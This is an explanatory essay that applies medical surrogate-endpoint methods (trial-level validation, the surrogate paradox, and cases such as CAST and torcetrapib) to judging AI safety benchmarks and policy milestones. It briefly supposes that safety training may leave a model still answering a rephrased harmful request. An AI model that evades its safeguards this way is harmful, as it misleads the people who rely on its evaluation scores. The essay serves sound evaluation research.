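# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a model for validating AI safety milestones

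## Surrogate endpoints and AI safety milestones

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because they can observe it sooner or more cheaply. For example, they measure blood pressure in place of strokes, and the amount of HIV in the blood in place of illness from the virus. The surrogate replaces the final outcome, which in medicine means how long and how well people live.

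AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, also depends on stand-ins. When a developer reports that its new model refuses more dangerous requests in a test than the last one did, or a government adopts a safety rule, funders and regulators take this as a sign that risk has gone down. Such intermediate results are called milestones. People in drug regulation have worked since at least the 1980s on a question closely parallel to whether a milestone deserves that trust. They have developed ways to test a stand-in and a legal route for acting on an uncertain one, and they have also made some fatal mistakes.

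### Measuring what a treatment does

The medical methods start from the randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. Apart from luck, the groups then differ only in what they receive. The treatment effect is the difference in results between the groups. If 30 of 100 patients have a stroke on placebo and 20 of 100 have one on the drug, the estimated effect is ten fewer strokes per hundred patients.

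In cancer trials, overall survival is the time from entry into the trial until death from any cause. Progression-free survival is the time from entry until the cancer grows or spreads, or the patient dies, whichever comes first. A patient whose tumour starts growing again after 8 months and who dies after 20 has a progression-free survival of 8 months and an overall survival of 20.

To compare two groups on such times, researchers usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of death (or progression) among treated patients who have not yet died (or progressed), divided by the same rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio for death of 0.75 means that treated patients die at three quarters of the comparison group's rate, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Because a trial includes only a sample of patients, the estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that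 it would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the trial. A ratio of 0.75 is fairly good evidence of benefit if the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.94, but if it runs from 0.55 to 1.02, the drug may have no effect, since the interval includes 1.

### Three grades of surrogate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, publishes a *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. Under US law, as quoted there, a surrogate "is not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit" and must be either known to predict that benefit or "reasonably likely" to do so. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health have turned this into three grades of surrogate in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016).

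A candidate surrogate is an endpoint that researchers are still evaluating for its ability to predict benefit. One example is "intrinsic capacity", a combined score for movement, cognition, mood, vitality and the senses. Researchers in a US programme hope to use it in trials of treatments for ageing.

A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to count as validated. The FDA may provisionally approve a drug based on its effect on such a surrogate, through a route called accelerated approval. For antibody drugs against early Alzheimer's disease, the FDA treats the clearing of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, as a reasonably likely surrogate.

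A validated surrogate is backed by a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. A manufacturer can then win ordinary approval without showing the benefit directly. LDL cholesterol has this status for drugs that lower it. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), validation usually requires several randomised trials, and observational studies alone are generally not enough. Some surrogates are exceptions because they more or less measure the disease itself. In hepatitis C, regulators accept the absence of the virus 12 weeks after treatment, largely on observational evidence, because doctors regard it as a cure.

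A surrogate's grade holds only for a stated disease and class of treatment. Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer, but Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) reports that it has little validity in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer on that measure, then withdrew the approval after follow-up studies found no effect on survival. The type of drug matters as much as the disease. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), discuss a review of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release the immune system against a tumour. Across those trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on progression-free survival and its effect on overall survival was 0.42, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.81, so the true relationship could be anywhere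 from negligible to strong. These drugs work differently from chemotherapy, so evidence for the surrogate from chemotherapy trials did not automatically apply to them. DeMets and colleagues warn that such evidence may not carry over even between drugs in the same class.

A surrogate can also have the official label without strong evidence behind it. The FDA's table has more than 200 entries but doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is for any of them, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complains in *Confirming Hope*. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates from trials in chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients, and only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations. For AI, "validated" is best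 used in its strict sense, which requires trials showing that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the final outcome.

### What a surrogate saves

Regulators accept these drawbacks because final outcomes can be very expensive to measure. In trials for osteoporosis, the thinning of bone with age, the outcome that matters is a fracture, and most participants never have one.

Suppose 3% of women on placebo and 2% of women on a drug break a hip during a trial. Researchers need about 3,800 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, according to the standard sample-size formula. Bone density changes in every participant, so if the drug shifts the average by half a standard deviation (half the typical spread between women), about 63 per group are enough. These figures are illustrative, but real trials show a gap in the same direction. *FDA Accepts Bone Mineral Density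 as Primary Endpoint*, an article on the trade news site MedPath, describes a planned trial with 400 patients over 24 months, compared with more than 10,000 for a traditional fracture study.

In December 2025 the FDA accepted bone density at the hip as a validated surrogate, but only for trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). According to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*, the project analysed 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients. The Institute for Progress puts the time from start to acceptance at 12 years, even though nobody had to run new trials. Future trials can be small because many earlier large trials recorded both bone density and fractures.

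### Two milestones in AI safety

An evaluation score is a grade for an AI model's behavior on a set of tasks or prompts, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests. Major laboratories often publish benchmark results when they release a model and, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes, present them as indicators of safety progress. In medical terms, the score is the surrogate, and the treatment is whatever the developer did to improve it, such as extra training or a filter on the model's answers.

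Policy adoption includes both laws and voluntary commitments by companies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its abilities are. Adoption fits the medical scheme less neatly because a funder who pays for advocacy sees it as the measured effect of the grant, while for everyone else the adopted policy is the treatment. Counting adoptions is perhaps closer to counting prescriptions than to measuring blood pressure, since the policy's effects have yet to show up.

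The two milestones can also depend on each other. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that current proposals for AI regulation wrongly assume that benchmarks can establish whether a system is safe. If so, a law that requires a passing score can reduce harm only to the extent that the score predicts harm.

### Three outcomes a milestone might stand for

"Reduced risk" can mean at least three different things, and whether a milestone can be validated depends heavily on which one its supporters mean.

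The nearest outcome is misbehaviour in deployment, such as giving real users dangerous medical advice or carrying out a request the system should have refused. Developers can sample real conversations and count these events before and after a change. Because they make many changes, they can in principle collect the kind of paired data that the osteoporosis researchers had. They do need to check these conversations rather than rely on benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

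Observable harm to people comes a step later and depends on what users do with the answers. A user may ignore a bad answer and come to no harm, or misread a good one and get no benefit. Injuries and financial losses also take longer to appear than bad answers, have causes besides the AI system, and mostly happen where the developer cannot see them. Researchers can still study them with randomised trials, or by comparing places that adopted a policy with places that did not, but they will have far fewer comparisons to work with.

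The outcome that matters most to many funders of AI safety is global catastrophe, which has never happened. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, by Anthropic's alignment researchers, gives "mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control" as examples. Because there are no catastrophe rates to compare between a treated group and a comparison group, there is no measured effect on the outcome for any milestone to predict. The direct form of medical validation is therefore unavailable, however good the score or the policy may be.

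People tend to treat evidence about one of these outcomes as evidence about the next. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, describes "proxy chains" in which people confuse a measure, such as a refusal rate, with events in the world. It also notes that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. Each link in such a chain needs its own evidence, so a developer who has shown that a score predicts misbehaviour would still need to show that it predicts injuries and, separately, that it predicts catastrophe.

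### How the medical idea reached AI

Early papers appealed to medicine in general terms. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), for example, cites drugs, bridges and food as products that people can trust because of rigorous testing. In 2026, three papers discussed surrogate endpoints specifically, each for a different purpose.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) try to explain why language models that excel in medical tests do poorly with the public. In their main case, models identified 95% of conditions when they received complete information in a single prompt. When ordinary people consulted the same models in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute about half of the gap to the way the test poses its questions,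 which a better test could fix. They attribute the other half to what people do with the answers, and see no remedy for it except behavioural studies and trials. They borrow from medicine the rule that a proxy needs its own validation, and the idea of testing in stages. Their estimate of the split comes from a single study, and they caution that it may not generalise.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) addresses the narrower question of which claims a developer may make when testers try and fail to provoke harmful output. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to support claims about common harms but far too small to support claims about rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur uses surrogate theory to add a second condition beyond sample size: the proxy must predict the real outcome in the population where people will use the system. Most of the mathematics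 concerns sample size.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) is the most literal application of surrogate endpoint methods to AI. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats each change to an AI product as one clinical trial, with an effect on the evaluation score and an effect on real users. Companies measure the effect on users with an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. He wanted a rule for when a team may skip that test and release a change based on its score alone. The usual checks, such as whether an automated grader agrees with human graders, are not enough, because they don't test whether a change in the score predicts a change for users. His outcomes are measures such as revenue and resolved support requests, so applying the method to safety would require measuring harm about as carefully as companies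 measure revenue.

None of the three papers considers policy adoption as a surrogate.

### What to ask of a milestone

Someone judging a milestone, whether to fund similar work or to rely on it in a decision, can borrow three questions from medicine. It is best to ask them in order.

A drug can improve a surrogate endpoint but cause harm in another way. For example, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack raised the death rate. In AI, safety training may teach a model to refuse one phrasing of a harmful request while it still answers another, and a company that has adopted a safety policy may feel free to release riskier models.

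To determine whether effects on the measure predict effects on the outcome, researchers need a collection of comparable interventions with both effects measured for each, not just one encouraging example. They also need to state clearly which of the three outcomes they are trying to predict.

For many AI safety milestones, a decision will be due before there is good evidence on whether meeting the milestone brings the intended benefit. Whether it is reasonable to act anyway depends on the harm that waiting would do and the harm that a wrong decision would do. It also depends on whether anyone has committed to finding out afterwards and to reversing the decision if the benefit does not appear.

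## Drugs that improved the measure and raised mortality

### Heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that these patients have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, often suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, and three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. The FDA approved the drugs for people with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias (irregular heart rhythms). Eventually more than 200,000 people a year took them in the United States, although nobody had yet run a trial of whether suppressing arrhythmias reduced deaths.

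The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Every patient first tried the drugs, and only those whose arrhythmia a drug suppressed could continue to the main comparison. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits, or 75%, had passed this stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. Because the surrogate had already improved in every patient they compared, CAST was an unusually clean test of whether that improvement benefited patients.

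The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs suppressed, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so they gave little warning of the extra deaths.

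Moricizine stayed in the trial longer. In a follow-on study, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. Among patients who continued in the long-term phase, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The CAST investigators did not know why the drugs killed people. In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) discuss a later explanation, which is that flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In heart muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off repeated extra beats. Experiments on dogs fit this explanation. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide provoked arrhythmias in dogs with a sudden shortage of blood to the heart at concentrations that doctors use in patients. In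 dogs whose heart attacks had healed, provoking arrhythmias took concentrations about 20 times higher.

Karakasis and colleagues also argue that cardiologists have applied CAST too widely. Almost four in five of its patients had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and only about one in five had normal pumping function. Doctors still use flecainide for other rhythm disorders. Even so, CAST has the strongest evidence of the cases here, because the death rate more than doubled and the preliminary report gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5 for the relative risk.

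### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to other particles in the blood. It also lowered LDL cholesterol, and doctors already knew from statins, an older class of drugs, that lowering LDL could prevent heart attacks.

Torcetrapib's manufacturer paid for a trial, ILLUMINATE, with 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but ended in December 2006 after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician. After one year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL had fallen by 25%. Yet they were more likely to die, with a hazard ratio of 1.58 (confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19),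 and more likely to have major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, with a hazard ratio of 1.25.

The investigators also found that systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) had risen by 5.4 mm Hg. Blood levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and can damage blood vessels directly, had risen too. Patients with larger changes in blood salts had died more often, which fits an excess of aldosterone. In a commentary on the trial, the lipid researcher Daniel Rader concluded that such "off-target" effects, meaning effects unrelated to the drug's intended action, probably contributed to the deaths.

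However, blood pressure alone is a poor explanation for the harm. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises in blood pressure died less often than those with smaller rises. Deaths from causes other than heart disease also rose, and the investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. So although the harm is well established, its cause is only probable.

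An earlier study had already found that torcetrapib did not slow the build-up of plaque in arteries, despite its effect on cholesterol, so the drug may have had little benefit to offset its harm. Fleming and Powers (2012) warn in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* that the statins' good record may not carry over to a class of drugs with different off-target effects.

### Intensive blood-sugar lowering

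Doctors monitor diabetes with a blood test called HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Fleming and Powers class it as a validated surrogate for the damage to small blood vessels that leads to blindness and kidney failure in type 2 diabetes. Patients with higher HbA1c also have more heart attacks and strokes, so it seemed reasonable to expect that lowering it to near normal would prevent some of these too.

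The ACCORD trial assigned 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to one of two HbA1c targets. Half had a target below 6%, and half had a target of 7% to 7.9%. Doctors could choose any combination of the available diabetes drugs to reach the target. ACCORD is perhaps the closest medical parallel to an AI developer working towards a required benchmark score, because the trial set a target and left the method open.

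The intensive group reached a lower median level, about 6.4% against 7.5%. But the ACCORD investigators reported in 2008 that 257 of its patients had died, against 203 in the other group, and they ended the intensive treatment early, after about three and a half years. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. This is weaker evidence than in CAST, since the interval almost includes 1. Non-fatal heart attacks became less common, which was part of what the treatment was designed to achieve.

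Fleming and Powers suggest that dangerously low blood sugar, which was much more common in the intensive group, may have been one reason for the extra deaths. However, when the ACCORD investigators later looked at individual patients, severe low blood sugar did not account for the difference in deaths between the groups. They also found that the extra deaths came mainly among patients whose HbA1c had stayed high despite intensive treatment. Continuing to treat patients aggressively when they did not respond may have been harmful, but nobody has identified with confidence why.

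### PI3K inhibitors in blood cancers

PI3K enzymes help cells grow and survive, and they are overactive in many blood cancers. Drugs that block them shrink tumours and delay the cancer's return. The FDA approved four of these drugs for blood cancers, beginning with idelalisib in 2014.

Duvelisib, approved in 2018, has the best-documented history. The DUO trial compared it with the antibody ofatumumab in 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing cancer of white blood cells, or the form of it that grows mainly in lymph nodes. The FDA based its approval on the 196 patients who had already had at least two treatments. Among them, the median time to progression or death was 16.4 months on duvelisib and 9.1 months on ofatumumab, with a hazard ratio of 0.40, according to *Duvelisib* by Richardson and his FDA colleagues (2022).

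Survival looked fine at that point too, with a hazard ratio for death of 0.82, but the confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 1.37, so a substantial increase in deaths was still possible. The FDA required the company to report survival after five years. By then the ratio in the same patients had risen to 1.06. Among everyone in the trial it was 1.09, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.51, and 80 of 160 patients on duvelisib had died, compared with 70 of 159 on the antibody.

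Deaths from side effects may have offset duvelisib's benefit against the cancer. Slightly fewer patients died of their cancer on duvelisib than on the antibody, 21 against 26, but 23 died of side effects, against 5 on the antibody, and most of these deaths were from infections. The comparison is somewhat unfair to duvelisib because patients took it for a median of 12 months and the antibody for only 5, which gave side effects more time to appear. It is also biased in the other direction, because 90 patients in the antibody group later switched to duvelisib and nine of them died of side effects, so the antibody group's death count includes some harm from duvelisib. DUO doesn't settle whether duvelisib shortens lives, but it does show that a 60% lower rate of progression or death brought no visible gain in survival.

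Concern about the whole class came from seeing similar results repeatedly. Richardson lists six randomised trials:

| Trial | Drug tested | Deaths with the drug | Deaths in the comparison group | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | duvelisib | 80 of 160 | 70 of 159 | 1.09 (0.79–1.51) |
| 312-0123 | idelalisib | 12 of 157 | 4 of 154 | 3.34 (1.08–10.39) |
| 313-0124 | idelalisib | 10 of 191 | 1 of 95 | 4.74 (0.60–37.12) |
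| 313-0125 | idelalisib | 27 of 320 | 9 of 155 | 1.51 (0.71–3.23) |
| CHRONOS-3 | copanlisib | 56 of 307 | 32 of 151 | 0.87 (0.57–1.35) |
| UNITY-CLL | umbralisib | not public | not public | 1.23 (not public) |

Most of these trials would prove little on their own. Only one of the published confidence intervals excludes 1, and the overall hazard ratio in CHRONOS-3 favours the drug, although the FDA was worried about early deaths in that trial. But in its class review, *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022), the FDA called possible survival losses across so many randomised trials unprecedented in oncology. In every completed trial, the drug had improved progression-free survival.

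The FDA concluded that toxicity was the likely cause of the higher death rates. These drugs block forms of PI3K found mainly in white blood cells, including healthy ones that fight infection and ones that keep the immune system from attacking the body. This put patients at risk of pneumonia, sepsis, and inflammation of the lungs, liver and gut. Fatal infections caused the higher death rates in the three idelalisib trials, all of which ended early. High doses may have added to the harm. Developers had generally looked for the highest dose patients could tolerate and had not adequately studied lower ones, some of which also seemed to work against the cancer. Companies withdrew several of the drugs' approved uses in 2021 and 2022, and umbralisib left the US market.

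### Voxelotor

Voxelotor, a drug for sickle cell disease, is a more recent case and harder to judge. The disease makes red blood cells stiffen, break down early and block small vessels. In 2019 the FDA gave voxelotor accelerated approval because it raises haemoglobin, the protein in these cells that carries oxygen. Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024, citing an imbalance in deaths and in the painful crises that blocked vessels cause.

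The evidence that voxelotor killed patients is suggestive at best, and nobody has established how it would have done so. The European Medicines Agency reported eight deaths on voxelotor and two on placebo in a trial of children at raised risk of stroke. If the two groups were of equal size and the drug had no effect on mortality, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Another trial had more deaths than doctors had expected, but it lacked an adequate comparison group, so it is hard to say how many would have occurred without the drug.

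### How a surrogate can mislead

Fleming and DeMets drew four causal diagrams to explain why a treatment can improve a surrogate without improving the final outcome. They cautioned that choosing among the diagrams for any particular drug involves speculation, because knowledge of diseases and drugs is incomplete.

In the simplest case, the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both her CD4 count and the risk of transmission. Fleming and Powers point out that a drug that raised the CD4 count late in pregnancy without reducing the amount of virus would not protect the baby.

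Two of the diagrams show diseases that lead to the final outcome by several paths, with the surrogate on only one of them. If a treatment acts only on the measured path, the surrogate can make it look better than it is, because the disease keeps doing damage by the others. If the treatment acts on an unmeasured path, the surrogate can make it look useless even when it works. This nearly happened with interferon gamma for children with a rare immune disorder. Researchers first planned to measure only whether the children's cells killed bacteria better, but before the trial began they decided to count infections too. The drug cut serious infections by 70% with no detectable effect on bacterial killing.

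In the last diagram, the treatment affects the final outcome through a mechanism independent of the disease process. Fleming and DeMets think this is usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate fails. Fleming and Powers place CAST, torcetrapib and ACCORD in this category, and PI3K inhibitors also belong in it if the FDA is right about toxicity. The cause of the voxelotor deaths is too uncertain to classify.

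The lethal cases understandably fall under the same diagram. A drug that only changes an irrelevant measure does not affect the death rate. To raise it, the drug has to do harm, either through a separate mechanism or by worsening another part of the disease. Torcetrapib may fit two diagrams. If HDL is not on the causal path, that would explain why raising it did not help, and the drug's effect on aldosterone would explain why more patients died.

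In trials of early cholesterol treatments, the intended effect and the side effects can be roughly measured separately. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 randomised trials in which treatment lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, about as doctors had hoped, but deaths from all other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality ended up 1% higher. In a later trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. The treatments shared a surrogate but had different side effects.

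Bone density has also been misleading as a surrogate. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35% over four years. The fluoride group had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. The FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate in 2025, but a new drug that builds poor-quality bone could still increase both density and fractures.

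### The surrogate paradox

In the most dangerous pattern, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the final outcome worse, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox in terms of average causal effects. The treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome are both positive, but the treatment's effect on the outcome is negative. The paradox can therefore occur even when the surrogate is a cause of the outcome and not just a correlate.

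An invented example with simple numbers shows how. Suppose 60% of patients have an arrhythmia without treatment, and a drug reduces this to 20%. Patients with the arrhythmia have a 4% risk of death and patients without it have a 2% risk. The expected mortality is then:

- without the drug: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.2%
- with the drug, judging by arrhythmia alone: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4%

Now suppose the drug also adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, whether or not they have an arrhythmia. Mortality with the drug is then 2.4% + 3% = 5.4%. Among 1,000 patients, doctors would expect the drug to reduce deaths from 32 to 24, but 54 people would die.

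Among treated patients, those who still had an arrhythmia would have a 7% risk of death, and those without one would have a 5% risk. Arrhythmia would also be associated with a higher risk of death among untreated patients. A researcher would therefore see the treatment's harm only by comparing total deaths between the two groups.

In the Normal Hematocrit trial, 1,233 patients with advanced kidney disease took either a standard or a high dose of a drug that increases haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. Fleming and Powers report that patients with higher haematocrit did better at both doses. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it promoted blood clots.

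### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Researchers have worked out sets of conditions under which the paradox cannot happen. A standard set has three, and Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026) include such assumptions in the supplement to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*. Score both the surrogate and the final outcome so that higher is better. Let m₁(s) be the average final outcome among treated people whose surrogate has the value s, and let m₀(s) be the same average among untreated people. A treatment cannot make the average outcome worse if:

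- among treated people, a better surrogate value never goes with a worse average outcome, so m₁(s) does not fall as s rises;
- the treatment improves the surrogate across its whole range, meaning that for any value s, at least as many treated as untreated people score above it;
- at every value of the surrogate, treated people do at least as well on average as untreated people, so m₁(s) is never below m₀(s).

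The proof is to write the treatment's total effect as the sum of two parts. One part is the change in average outcome when the distribution of surrogate values shifts from untreated to treated, with m₁ used throughout. The first two conditions guarantee that this part is not negative. The other part is the average gap between m₁(s) and m₀(s) over the untreated distribution, and the condition on that gap guarantees that it is not negative either.

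In the invented example, the first part raises survival by 0.8 percentage points, because fewer people have arrhythmias. The second part lowers it by 3 points, because treated people die more often than untreated people with the same arrhythmia status. Together they lower survival by 2.2 points, which matches the rise in mortality from 3.2% to 5.4%. The drug meets the first two conditions but fails the one that compares treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value.

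That is also the hardest condition to check. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) explains that researchers can evaluate such conditions only in an earlier study that recorded both the surrogate and the final outcome. In a new study that records only the surrogate, they have to assume the conditions still hold. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a treatment may violate one and still be beneficial.

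Later work has reduced the second problem more than the first. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* gives conditions that researchers can test with observed data. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe these conditions as sufficient and almost necessary to exclude the paradox in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. But the surrogate alone can't show whether a new drug has a lethal side effect.

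### What famous failures leave out

These drugs are famous because they failed, so a list of them cannot be used to estimate how often a good result on a surrogate turns out to be wrong. Fleming and DeMets chose most of their examples to show that failure is possible, and a drug that improved both its surrogate and survival would not have shown that.

Blood pressure has mostly been a reliable surrogate, though how reliable depends on the outcome. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis, presented to an FDA committee in 2005, of trials that tested several classes of drugs in a total of about 500,000 patients. Larger reductions in blood pressure reliably went with fewer strokes, but they predicted heart attacks and deaths less well, and heart failure poorly.

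Fleming and DeMets cite a less selective count, from a review of 16 major early HIV trials. Treatment significantly improved CD4 cell counts in 13 of them, and in 7 of those 13 it also delayed AIDS or death, so a good CD4 result correctly predicted a clinical benefit about half the time. The other 6 include treatments that failed to help along with any that did harm, and the figure covers only one surrogate and one generation of drugs. Broader figures exist on how often drugs with provisional approval go on to show a benefit.

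### Questions to ask about other effects

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. The first is whether the treatment might worsen the final outcome without acting through the surrogate. The second is whether something else might explain why the surrogate goes with better outcomes. For example, patients whose tumours shrink may live longer partly because they were stronger to begin with. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the final outcome in another. If a drug lowered blood pressure in many young patients who were in little danger from it but raised it in a few older patients who were in great danger, average blood pressure could improve while deaths rose.

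The answers depend on judgement, and for a new treatment they are often guesses. For the route that bypasses the surrogate, the drug cases suggest some more specific questions, which apply equally to a change in an AI model or a new safety policy:

- What else does the intervention change, and who is measuring it? The ILLUMINATE investigators could suspect aldosterone because they had measured it. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous medical questions could also check whether it now turns away people who need urgent advice.
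- How much good could the measure do at best? In the invented example, eliminating every arrhythmia would lower mortality by only 1.2 percentage points. Any side effect that added more than that would make the drug harmful, however well it worked on the surrogate.
- How hard is the intervention pushing? ACCORD's doctors were pursuing an ambitious target, and the makers of PI3K inhibitors used doses near the limit of what patients could tolerate. Evidence that a modest improvement is safe may not extend to a large one.
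- Does the evidence for the measure come from interventions with the same side effects? Statins could not reveal what torcetrapib would do, and a benchmark's record with one training method may say little about the next.
- Would anyone have noticed the harm by now? CAST's investigators found it because they counted deaths, when non-fatal problems looked the same in both groups. In DUO, the survival estimate moved from mildly favourable to mildly unfavourable only with longer follow-up, which the company carried out because the FDA had required it.

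## Testing whether a measure predicts the outcome

To estimate how much benefit, if any, to expect when a treatment improves a surrogate, researchers compare earlier treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the final outcome. Asking about side effects helps researchers see where a surrogate might mislead them, but it doesn't provide this estimate.

### Three levels of evidence

After regulators approve a drug, a health technology assessment agency decides whether the health system should pay for it. These agencies have been more sceptical of surrogates than regulators have, and many sort the evidence for a surrogate into three levels. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) applies the levels to chronic kidney disease.

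The lowest level is biological plausibility, meaning the surrogate lies on the path from the disease to the final outcome. For kidney disease, researchers use the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. GFR is about as plausible as a surrogate can be, because no patient reaches kidney failure without a fall in it.

The middle level is individual-level association. Patients whose GFR falls faster are more likely to develop kidney failure, and researchers can show this in any large group of patients, randomised or not.

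The highest level is trial-level association. Researchers need many randomised trials to check whether the treatments that did more to slow the fall in GFR also prevented more kidney failure. Agencies give this level the most weight. The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST show why, since their surrogate had support at both lower levels and the drugs still raised mortality.

Companies often submit weaker evidence than this. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, reviewed 47 appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, the agency for England and Wales. Eighteen relied on surrogates, with 37 surrogates in total. Companies supported 11 of these with randomised trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion, and gave no evidence for the other 7. The documents quantified how an effect on the surrogate translates into an effect on the final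 outcome for only two of the 37. Similarly, Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, report that the US FDA approved 55 uses of cancer drugs based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, and that 36 of those approvals had no trial-level study behind them.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making*, he wanted a surrogate that could stand in for the final outcome in a hypothesis test, so that a valid test of "the treatment does not change the surrogate" would also be a valid test of "the treatment does not change the outcome". Write Z for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate and T for the final outcome. The central condition is

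P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of the outcome. For survival times, Prentice wrote this condition in terms of the death rate at each moment, which may depend on the surrogate's history up to then but not on the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must change the average risk.

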